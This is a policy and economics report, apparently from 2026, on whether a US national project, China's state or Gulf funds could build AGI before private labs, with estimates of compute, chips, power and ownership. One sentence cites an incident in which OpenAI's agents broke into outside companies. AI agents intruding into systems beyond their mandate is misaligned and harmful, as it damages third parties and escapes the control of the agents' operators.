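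Time would be a harder constraint than money on building the gas plants. Berg and Ho put the cost of 7.4 GW of gas plants at about $8 billion, so 18.5 GW would cost about $20 billion, less than a tenth of one year's budget. But an earlier Epoch AI study found that power stations above 3 GW usually take about five years to build. Berg and Ho expect government backing to shorten that, citing huge gas plants that Egypt built unusually fast.

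They chose a single site as the hardest case, and spreading the run over many sites would avoid most of the problem. But the security experts who want a national project tend to reject this. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between distant campuses would be too vulnerable, even on private fibre. A secret project would therefore need most of its electricity in one region, while an open, commercial-style project could use electricity wherever it is already available.

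### The estimate with the spending and chips of 2026

A government that spent Berg and Ho's budget now would be only one of several very large customers, though the sum seemed enormous in July 2025. If half of what the four largest companies invest goes to AI in the United States, together they already spend one and a half times that budget.

Computing power may also be getting cheaper faster than Berg and Ho assumed. Their figures imply a cost of about $44,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026 and $34,000 in 2027, including costs other than hardware. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 works out to about $32,500 per H100-equivalent in June 2026. If that estimate includes the buildings, prices have fallen to the level assumed for 2027 a year early.

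By a rough count, the 27 million H100-equivalents will probably exist even without a national project. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. If three-quarters were American-owned, that is 15 million. Half of the four companies' 2026 spending, or $370 billion, would buy about 11 million more at Colossus 2's cost, for a total of 26 million. That total could easily be off by a third in either direction, and some equipment paid for in 2026 will not run until later. Still, American companies will probably reach 27 million some time in 2027, about when Berg and Ho expected.

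So enough chips could exist in time, but the project would also have to acquire them. A 100-day run that finishes by 31 December 2027 has to start by late September, little more than nine months from now. It would need about 29 million H100-equivalents, or nineteen times the November 2026 capacity of Colossus 2. In those nine months the government would have to take the chips from their owners, deal with the customers who had paid to use them, and link many sites well enough to keep utilisation at 40%. Nobody has publicly shown a training run near that scale.

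A new 18 GW site could not be built by September. SpaceX, among the fastest builders in the industry, took 21 months from clearing the land to bring Colossus 2 to 1.25 GW.

A more modest project that pooled five sites the size of Colossus 2 for 100 days in 2027 could still perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the fivefold growth continues, the largest private run at the end of 2027 would use about 3 × 10²⁸, so the government would lead by perhaps four months. On the same trend, private labs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ early in 2029. If pooling saves a year, a government project that started now could reach that scale around early 2028 at best. The date in Berg and Ho's headline was conceivable for a project that started in 2025, but it is no longer realistic.

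### Would the government build AGI or buy it?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, accepts most of Aschenbrenner's premises. He agrees that investment in AI will grow enormously, that AI will be able to do all cognitive work and that armed forces will depend on it. He doubts that a Manhattan Project follows, because much the same was true of electricity, steel, explosives and computers. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private companies produce most of it and the American government is just one of their customers.

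Tabarrok argues that governments only need to keep the last few steps of producing a military technology secret. Anyone can study jet engines, but a rival cannot build a B-2 bomber without its blueprints and its engineers. He thinks AI will be similar, with agencies combining a general model with their own secret data and tools, which they are already good at guarding. He considers nuclear weapons the exception among military technologies because the state oversees almost all of their production.

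Defenders of a national project reply that a trained model is much easier to steal than an industry. A spy who copies a model's parameters has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, whereas learning how to generate electricity still leaves the power stations to be built. The tools around the model offer little protection, because a few engineers can often build them in months. The Hugging Face attack gives this reply some support, since OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies without any secret military data, so a general model can already perform some of the functions of a weapon.

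The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Aschenbrenner himself draws a comparison with Boeing, a private company that sells bombers to the government, and his main concern is theft. If the government can make private labs secure enough, Tabarrok's arrangement addresses much of that concern without a merger. Harris and Harris want better security at the labs whether or not a national project follows. So far the government has bought AI from companies and asked them to accept outside checks, as Tabarrok would predict.

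### Merging the labs and testing the method

Berg and Ho's estimate leaves out the time a merger would take. The labs have different code, chips, data and ways of working, and their managers would have to decide whose to keep while the best researchers considered whether to stay. A badly run organisation with ten times the money can progress more slowly than a well-run one. While several labs compete, the country benefits from whichever is managed best, and it would lose that advantage if they merged. Pooling saves about a year at most, so a year of disrupted research would cancel the gain.

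Security rules would make the disruption worse. Aschenbrenner wants extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, and they see Chinese family and financial ties as an espionage risk. A project that excluded these people would lose much of the expertise it was meant to bring together.

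Supporters can answer that the government could avoid most of the reorganisation by leaving one lab's managers in charge and giving them the other companies' chips. But the other labs' knowledge would then be harder to use, and their shareholders would presumably want payment.

Berg and Ho acknowledge that trial runs are another source of delay. Developers usually work up to a much larger training run in stages, because faults in the hardware, data or method may appear only at a new scale. They note that GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than OpenAI had expected. The project's run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4, which used 5 × 10²⁶. If compute rose about tenfold with each trial, the project would first need trial runs of 5 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

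With 27 million H100-equivalents, the project could finish those two runs in about three days and 27 days, respectively. Working out what went wrong and fixing it is slower, and extra chips speed it up only a little. Private labs may also have done part of the scaling up already without publishing the figures. Trial runs might therefore add months rather than years to the schedule, but that delay would use up most of the time the project hopes to gain.

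A cautious project would choose to be slower still. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends requiring developers to make a positive case for safety before each new stage and letting a board of technical experts refuse permission. She also wants the project's leaders to remain free to abandon the race if they cannot control what they are building. These rules are sensible for a dangerous technology, but they are hard to reconcile with the Commission's aim of racing to AGI.

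### Taiwan and sabotage

A war over Taiwan, which Berg and Ho mention, is the event most likely to persuade Americans to start a national project, but it could also deprive the project of chips. Most of the manufacturing and packaging of advanced AI chips takes place in Taiwan, as Harris and Harris point out. According to United Daily News, the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* warns that China is developing the means to blockade the island, which could disrupt the world's supply of semiconductors. China also has a military readiness goal for 2027, when the largest part of the project's chips would arrive.

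If chip deliveries stopped at the end of the second year, the compute estimate based on the budget would fall from 1.2 × 10²⁹ to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Berg and Ho reply that a war might make the government try harder. Pooling would also matter more, because it uses chips already in the country, which a government at war could take more easily. The United States might then have a state-run project that was ahead of its private labs but less advanced than those labs would have been in peacetime.

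Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state will act against a rival that openly tries to dominate the world with AI. The state could spy on the rival's project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centre. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think a Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke these attacks.

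The project could not rely on secrecy for protection. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its energy use would be impossible to hide. China could also harm the project without attacking anything, because its factories make many of the generators, transformers and other components that American data centres need. It could delay deliveries and blame ordinary shortages.

But Harris and Harris think sabotage is just as likely if private companies keep developing frontier AI. A rival that fears American superintelligence has little reason to care who owns it, and company sites are easier to attack. Harris and Harris propose a secure data centre and American operations to slow China's work, though those operations would invite more retaliation.

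Private ownership probably gives little protection once a lab comes close to AGI. Before that point, it does matter whether a project is private or state-run. Private labs sell their models in much of the world and can describe their work as ordinary business. If Congress funded a programme in order to beat China, the United States would be declaring a hostile purpose years before the programme had anything to defend, and a single huge site would give an attacker one obvious target. However, China might hesitate to attack a government facility, because that is more plainly an act of war than attacking a company.

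### A state monopoly on chips

A government could end private frontier training without nationalising any lab. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Defense Production Act gives the president power to make companies accept certain defence contracts and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If the government used those powers to reserve the largest supplies of AI chips for its own project, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their shareholders, staff and existing models but could not train larger ones. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

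Berg and Ho's count of 27 million H100-equivalents already implies such a monopoly, at least for 100 days, because using that many chips would leave American companies with none to train on. The Commission's DX rating would restrict companies less. They could keep the chips they have, but would have to wait for new ones until suppliers had filled the government's orders.

A government monopoly would raise the odds that a state project builds AGI first more than any gain in speed would. With no private competitors at home, even a slow project that paused for safety or spent a year merging teams could be the first in the country to build AGI. The forecast that a state will build AGI first would then come true because the government had stopped the other American developers.

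The monopoly would last only as long as building AGI required more chips than anyone else could obtain. As methods improve, a lab that had lost access to 500,000 chips might eventually be able to build AGI with 50,000. American companies also own and rent data centres abroad, where an order from Washington would be harder to enforce.

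## China's state-directed route

The Chinese government already has powers that an American national project would need emergency orders or new laws to use. It owns the telephone carriers, the grid companies and the largest banks, and it works with chipmakers to decide who gets the output of the most advanced factories. These powers make China look like the state most likely to build AGI first, but companies build its best models, and they have far less computing power than their American rivals.

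### Who builds the models

Five companies make most of China's leading models. DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud business, makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes Doubao. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes GLM. These companies choose what to train, and they release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can run and modify them.

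The state has its own laboratories, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is among the strongest. It trains open-weight models called InternLM and runs OpenCompass, a system that compares models on hundreds of tests (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). In that set of reports, which the Asia Society published after Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, Triolo thinks the laboratory may be the most capable institution in China for evaluating frontier models. But he found little public evidence that it can make companies hand over a model before release.

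China's state laboratories were once closer to the frontier of AI research. In 2021 the government-supported Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, who led that work, also co-founded Zhipu, and the best-known Chinese models now come from companies like Zhipu.

| Developer | Who controls it | The state's part | Degree of state involvement |
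|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Several small stakes | State-backed |
| Alibaba | Managers of a listed company | Regulation and local incentives | Private lab |
| ByteDance | Founders and private investors | 1% of a Chinese subsidiary, with a board seat | Private lab |
| Moonshot | Founders and private investors | Regulation | Private lab |
| Zhipu | Managers of a listed company | Investment by several city governments | State-backed |
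| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A government-supported institute | Funding and oversight | State-run |

The labels describe ownership and support, and probably understate what officials could do if they chose to. Graylin and colleagues write that central and local governments are asking start-ups for shares, and that companies hoping to sell abroad often resist because foreign customers distrust state ownership.

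### How much of DeepSeek the state owns

Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as "partially state-owned". Company records support the statement, but the stakes they show are small.

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), about 20 billion of it from Liang. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by Liang, with no voting rights and no chance to sell for five years. The only exception was China's state-owned National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which bought shares in DeepSeek directly and can vote them. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* adds that the fund is also free to sell, though Reuters could not verify the terms.

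The state fund has little voting power in DeepSeek. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) puts its July holding at about 0.28%. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports on another investor's stock-exchange filing, which implied that DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan. At that valuation, the state fund's stake was worth roughly 1 billion yuan, or $145 million.

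Larger state companies joined a second round in November. The new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a single partnership, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). China Mobile, a state carrier, and an entity under Citic Securities, a state-controlled broker, each supplied about 7.7% of the partnership's money, which gives each about 1.3% of DeepSeek. China Telecom, another state carrier, put in less.

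The state holdings visible in these records total 3–4%, including the state fund's stake, which the new shares will have diluted to about 0.23% if the fund bought no more. The true figure could be higher, since funds that look private may also manage state money. Liang still has 67.4%, down from 81.65% in June, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

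Liang owns two-thirds of the company, so he can outvote all the other shareholders together. The state may have more influence than its votes give it, because DeepSeek has no conventional business model and investors expect the government to support it in the long run. DeepSeek depends on that expectation, so it is likely to listen to officials. On the public evidence, though, it is a state-backed lab controlled by its founder rather than a state-run project.

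### The 2 trillion yuan plan

The Chinese state's role could grow most in computing. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on data centres. The centres would form one connected network by 2028, and state carriers such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. At least 80% of the technology, including the chips, would come from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital.

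If the Chinese government carried out this draft plan, it would own much of the country's new computing power and could decide which companies used it. That would make Chinese AI development state-directed, even if DeepSeek and Alibaba still designed the models.

The plan's 400 billion yuan a year, or about $59 billion, is a large sum for a government but only 8% of the $740 billion that the four largest American technology companies are spending in 2026. The cost of SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone should reach $58 billion early in 2027. The plan looks more serious as a share of the economy, at about 0.3% of Chinese GDP, not far below the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% of American GDP.

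Comparing spending in dollars somewhat understates what China can build. Bloomberg notes that Chinese data centres generally cost less because labour, components and construction are cheaper and local governments offer incentives. But cheaper construction brings limited savings, because chips make up most of the cost. The building would have been about 30% of the total cost of the original Colossus, so halving the price of construction would save about 15%.

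The plan also leaves out private Chinese companies. Alibaba has promised at least 380 billion yuan over three years, and ByteDance reportedly planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026. Adding their annual spending to the state's gives roughly $100 billion, about a seventh of what the four American companies spend. Even if each dollar bought twice as much in China, the American companies' spending would still buy more than three times as much.

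### What Beijing has adopted since June

The government has since committed to the network, but not publicly to the draft's budget or its quota for Chinese technology. On 18 June Li Chao, spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said market forces would play the decisive role in building it. China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026) reports that she limited the government's part to coordination and policy guidance. A month later, *Six Networks*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, also expected the computing network to rely mainly on corporate investment.

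That may contradict the report of funding by government bonds less than it seems to, because officials can call China Mobile's spending corporate investment even though the state owns the company. China Mobile already plans to triple its AI computing power by 2028 using Chinese chips, according to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*.

The most concrete document came from the industry ministry on 7 September. It sets a goal of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing power by 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群* (2026). (One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.) The ministry also calls for clusters of at least 100,000 chips and more work on adapting software to Chinese chips. The document's 3.8 trillion yuan of investment covers all information infrastructure, including telephone networks, so this figure does not represent a larger version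 of the June plan.

Later documents mostly repeat these aims. A national plan published in October promises to speed up the network (Yicai's *国家信息化“十五五”规划*, 2026). In the same month the government opened China National Data Group, a state company whose tasks include developing data resources that AI developers could train on (Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*). A roadmap that three agencies released on 26 November calls for clusters of more than 10,000 chips (bdnews24's *China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus*, 2026), which is a modest size for frontier training.

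The industry ministry's target is also modest. Chinese statistics normally measure AI computing in 16-bit arithmetic, so 1 EFLOPS equals about 1,000 H100s. China had 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The whole country therefore had the equivalent of 2.2 million H100s, twice what Colossus 2 had that month. The 2030 target would equal 9.8 million H100s, half of what the trend fitted by Pilz and colleagues gives for the leading machine alone that year.

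China will probably beat the target. Its capacity rose by 37% in the first half of 2026 and would need to grow by only about 40% a year after that. The official count also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But a government that expected to have the most computing power in the world by 2030 would have set higher targets.

### Chips

Since October 2022 the United States has banned the sale of the best AI chips to China and tightened the rules several times. Chinese companies cannot easily make replacements. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest features on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC therefore has to print the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and spoils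 more chips. Chinese contacts told Graylin that a usable domestic EUV machine was about five years away.

An American official told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while other estimates were several times higher. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the 910C, in 2026. Each is about 80% as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so all of them together would give China less than a third of the computing power that Colossus 2 had in November.

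A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could reduce that number further. The United States banned exports of this memory to China in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's main maker of it, could supply enough in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei stockpiled foreign memory before the ban, but that supply will run out. CXMT is now raising money on the stock market, partly to make more high-bandwidth memory.

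Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. At the Shanghai conference it showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links 8,192 new Ascend 950 chips so that they behave almost like one computer. Huawei rates each chip at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, half the speed of an H100, so the whole system equals about 4,100 H100s. Matching Colossus 2 would take more than 360 such systems. Graylin and colleagues consider the approach expensive but workable for training, and think it works less well for serving customers cheaply.

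Chinese engineers have still managed to get large clusters running. A cluster in Zhengzhou with 100,000 Chinese-made chips opened in August 2026 as part of a national supercomputing network, before Argonne had found investors for a machine with the same number of better chips. If every chip in Zhengzhou were as good as an H100, the cluster could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) in about 145 days. It would likely take longer, because the chips are probably slower than H100s and scientists share the cluster.

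So far, Chinese companies have preferred Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. They mostly use Blackwell chips through partners outside China, according to Graylin, and Moonshot has allegedly done so in Southeast Asia. Zhipu has shown that Huawei chips can work too by training a version of GLM-5.2 on them. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move smaller jobs to Huawei chips first, and full training runs only when Huawei's new system has proved reliable or relying on Nvidia's supply becomes too risky. In the meantime, engineers have to adapt the same models to two kinds of hardware, which takes time away from research.

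Smuggling provides more Nvidia chips, though nobody knows how many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A single company with 140,000 chips would have almost enough for the Grok 4-sized run in 100 days, but smugglers sell to many buyers in small lots.

Legal imports have so far done little to help. Washington has agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the H100's speed and more memory, but Bloomberg reported in June that shipments had not begun. Part of the reason may be that the Chinese government wants companies to buy Chinese chips. In May a state agency cleared nine types of them for use in sensitive sectors. If Beijing only wanted to build AGI quickly, it would take every H200 it could get, but it also wants to be independent of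 American suppliers and seems willing to accept slower models for a while to achieve this.

Supporters say the controls are working, citing the two-generation lag in Huawei's chips and projections in Congress that China will not make an equivalent of the H200 until 2028. Critics answer that the controls led Chinese companies to learn to train offshore and build larger systems from weaker parts, skills they will keep if Washington relaxes the rules. Graylin thinks the controls do hinder China but that each further tightening would achieve less. The near-term setback matters more to who builds AGI first, because skills that become useful in 2030 won't help much if someone builds it in 2028.

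### Power

China has no comparable shortage of electricity. It added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration, while the US Energy Information Administration counted about 53 GW added in the United States. The tenfold difference exaggerates China's advantage, because about four-fifths of the Chinese total was wind and solar, which run well below their rated output most of the time. Electricity consumption is a better guide, and in China it rose by about 500 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 56 GW, or six times what the projected leading machine of 2030 would need.

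The government can also put data centres in regions with surplus power. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, for example, have more wind and solar power than they can easily send east, and officials encourage companies to build there and use the power locally. An American developer who finds a good site may still wait years for a grid connection.

China's cheap and plentiful power partly makes up for its inefficient chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that a 2025 Huawei system with 384 of its 910C chips needed about 560 kW for roughly the performance of 300 H100s, or 1.9 kW per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 uses 0.83 kW per H100-equivalent. Matching Colossus 2's performance with these Huawei chips would take about 2.8 GW for the computing hardware instead of 1.25 GW. China could supply the difference without much trouble.

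China could not supply the chips as easily as the electricity. A Chinese copy of Colossus 2 would need about 1.9 million 910Cs, more than three years of production at the rate planned for 2026. Extra electricity would not speed up chip production, and it is a small part of the cost. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for Colossus 2 at its June size costs about $0.7 billion a year, while the purchase price spread over five years is about $7 billion a year. Free electricity would therefore reduce the combined cost by less than a tenth.

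China's electricity would matter more if its factories could make several million good AI chips a year. American companies would then be trying to secure turbines and grid connections while China could connect new data centers almost as fast as it built them.

### Money

The Chinese state can borrow for projects that no private lender would finance. Its special bonds often run for more than ten years, and its banks and carriers can accept low returns for a long time. State financing could matter more in China than in America, because Chinese labs earn little at home. Graylin found that Chinese businesses and consumers pay for video generation but hardly for text models, so the labs depend increasingly on foreign customers.

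State credit also has limits. Local governments, which usually pay for much of China's infrastructure, now earn less than half as much from land sales as they did in 2021, and Beijing has restricted their borrowing. Herald Business' *China to invest $1.03tr in nationwide infrastructure push* cites an anonymous government adviser who told Reuters that the wider infrastructure programme had little economic justification and would lead to more borrowing to repay old debts. The adviser's criticism covered water, pipes and logistics as well as computing, but the same governments have to fund all of them.

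Chinese officials have also spent badly on computing before. Regions built data centres separately, with different chips and standards, and many stood partly idle. China Central Television's *又一万亿级投资周期开启！* (2026) reports that the members of the supercomputing network once used less than half of their capacity. They now reportedly run at full load because the network moves jobs to wherever chips are free. The claim comes from the company that operates the Zhengzhou centre, so it deserves some caution. Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) reports that a monitoring system now covers about 70% of the country's AI computing resources.

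The waste arises because local officials' careers depend on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, and on finishing national projects quickly. A new data centre helps with several of these as soon as it opens, whether or not anyone trains a good model in it.

Connecting the sites will reduce idle time but won't turn them into one large training cluster. The network can send small, separate jobs to whichever machines are free, but the chips in a training run all work on the same model and must exchange large amounts of data every few seconds. The network delay between the main Chinese hubs is up to 20 milliseconds, and in that time a single H100 at 40% utilisation does about 8 trillion calculations. Developers can arrange the work so that distant sites exchange data less often, but this is much harder when the sites have different chips. The money spent on scattered centres is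 therefore less useful for building AGI than the national total suggests.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

Many Americans who want a national project believe that China already has one. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that proposed a US programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, defended the proposal by saying that China was racing towards AGI. The Chinese Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, but the phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

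The government's treatment of DeepSeek is better evidence. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that the state fund invested in DeepSeek, whose founder repeatedly told investors in May that AGI was his goal. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including some not yet released. A government would be unlikely to consider such limits if it saw the models as ordinary software. Lab leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their models, so either they did not know about the discussions or the limits under consideration were narrower.

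There is more public evidence that Beijing puts adoption first. Its "AI Plus" policy of 2025 aims to get AI agents and devices into 70% of their intended uses by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Bloomberg describes the computing network as a way to bring AI into health care, transport and city management. The industry ministry wants data centres for running models to be built according to demand. Chinese labs tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several.

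Kristy Loke, one of the contributors to the Asia Society reports, goes further, arguing that by building its strategy on openness and shared benefits, Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months at the frontier is decisive. Her argument relies heavily on a speech by President Xi Jinping to an international audience, which is unlikely to reveal secret ambitions. But it fits the way the government spends its money. The Chinese plans spread chips over eight hubs, ten clusters and users in 31 provinces and regions, whereas a state racing to AGI would give most of them to one or two labs.

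A government that wants AI to do human work in every factory will eventually need something close to AGI, so this aim differs from building AGI mainly in urgency. The chip factories and 100,000-chip clusters would be useful for both. Beijing could also have a secret project, but it would have to take its chips from the same small supply, and DeepSeek and Alibaba would notice the loss. On present evidence, the Chinese government wants AGI if it is achievable, but has not organised the country around getting it before anyone else.

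### The distance to the American frontier

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months. The hardware gap is much larger. China's official total at the end of 2025 was 1.6 million H100-equivalents, while American companies probably owned about 15 million.

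Chinese labs have evidently done well with the resources they have. Copying the leaders may have saved them some experiments, but it can't explain all of their success, because DeepSeek and others have also published efficient methods of their own.

However, comparisons between released models may understate the American lead. A company can use its best model internally for months before selling access, and American labs have become more cautious about releases. Chinese labs have strong commercial reasons to publish quickly, because an open-weight model attracts foreign customers only while it is new.

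### What would have to change

The most direct way for China to take the lead would be to get many more advanced chips. If the US government allowed large sales of Blackwell chips, or did nothing to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, those companies could train much larger models within a year or two. Making chips domestically depends on SMIC's yields, CXMT's memory and eventually EUV machines, and looks unlikely to close the gap before 2030. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of the supply of new chips to American companies, but they would keep the chips they already have.

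Beijing could also concentrate the chips in the country. If all 2.2 million H100-equivalents in China in June 2026 worked on one training run for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 15 times the compute used to train Grok 4 and about three times the trend estimate for the largest private run in mid-2026. In practice, the government could combine only a fraction of these chips, because they are scattered and of many types. Even with all of them, China would lead for only about eight months if private training runs kept growing at the same rate, and the companies that need those chips every day would have to stop work during the run.

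A breakthrough in methods could matter more than either. If someone found a way to build AGI with a tenth of the expected computing power, China's shortage would be much less serious. Its labs are also good at getting results from limited hardware. A long halt to American training, after an accident or by law, would also give Chinese labs time to catch up.

In either of those cases, the first AGI would probably come from a company such as DeepSeek, and Beijing would have to decide what to do with it. Beijing could plausibly take control faster than Washington, because it already regulates the labs closely, owns the carriers that would run many of the data centres and answers to no independent court. China is therefore the country where the state is most likely to direct the work that leads to AGI, or to take over the model soon after a company finishes it. But a state-run laboratory could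 train the first AGI only if Beijing also moved researchers and chips out of the companies that now use them best.

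## Gulf sovereign funds and European public computing

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have enough money and energy for very large data centres, but they cannot make advanced AI chips. The makers of the best chips depend on machines from ASML, which is based in the European Union, but Europeans still buy the chips from American companies. Any government in either region that wants a frontier cluster therefore needs the US government's permission, or at least its goodwill.

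### What the Gulf states are building and buying

The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That would buy about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's cost per unit, three times as many as the site had in November 2026, so a lack of money alone would not keep the UAE from the frontier.

The UAE's largest project is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, announced with the US government in May 2025. The campus would cost about $130 billion at the $26–27 billion per gigawatt of the big American sites. It would have more than half the power expected from the trend for the leading machine of June 2030. The definite plans are much smaller. OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati technology company G42 announced a 1 GW project there, Stargate UAE, and expected to open the first 200 MW in 2026. Once fully running, that phase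 would have 4% of the campus's planned power and about a sixth of Colossus 2's power.

Saudi Arabia is relying on Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Humain plans to invest more than $100 billion and aims for 2,200 MW of data centre capacity, less than twice what Colossus 2 already has. They list poor execution among the risks.

The Gulf funds also own parts of American labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund set up in 2024 to invest in AI, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and was one of the first four investors in the American Stargate project. By holding shares in three rival labs, MGX is diversifying as an ordinary investor would. Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX. That sum would be about 0.24% of the combined company at the $1.25 trillion merger value.

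State institutions in Abu Dhabi have trained models of their own. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 180B in 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using chips rented from Amazon. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token:

**6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

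That is less than 1% of the compute used for Grok 4. The state-funded Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence makes the K2 family of models. It built the first version of its reasoning model, K2 Think, on an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba. Falcon and K2 are state-run projects in the strict sense, but both are far from the frontier.

### Chip licences, shares and buildings

The American government decides how many advanced chips the Gulf states can import. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies easy access and capped imports for most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, and has since negotiated with buyers individually. Reuters reported a preliminary deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.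 A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

The licences that followed were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The full allocation for each company equals about 88,000 H100s, enough for a 100-day training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is somewhat more than half the size of Grok 4's training run, and the trend for the largest private run was already well above Grok 4. Washington can raise the limit, but it can also attach new conditions. The UAE has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

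Buying Chinese chips instead would put the American supply at risk, and China does not have enough for its own labs.

Owning part of an American lab does not guarantee a Gulf state access to its frontier models. A stake of 1% or 2% gives the state a share of the profits but very few votes. A larger stake might buy a board seat, but American law would still apply to the models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, with no exemption for foreign shareholders.

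In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) sees the Gulf funds as part of a wider shift. He argues that nationalisation usually begins with stakes, subsidies and public computing, well before any seizure, and by this measure has already begun. Yet he wants states to hold their shares passively, through a separate fund with capped or suspended voting rights, so that ministers cannot interfere with a model's answers or protect its maker from regulators. Because a passive fund lets citizens share in the profits but gives their government no say over what the lab trains, the lab would be state-backed at most, rather than state-run.

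Hosting a data centre gives a government more leverage than a small shareholding does. The host can cut off the electricity or send police into the building, and might seize a copy of a model running there. But it would then lose its supply of new chips, and it would still lack the researchers and methods to train a successor. The lab could carry on at its other sites, so the threat would be serious only if it had put much of its computing in one country. If OpenAI trained the first AGI in Abu Dhabi, a private lab would still have built it, though with Emirati land, power and money.

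### Europe's AI gigafactories

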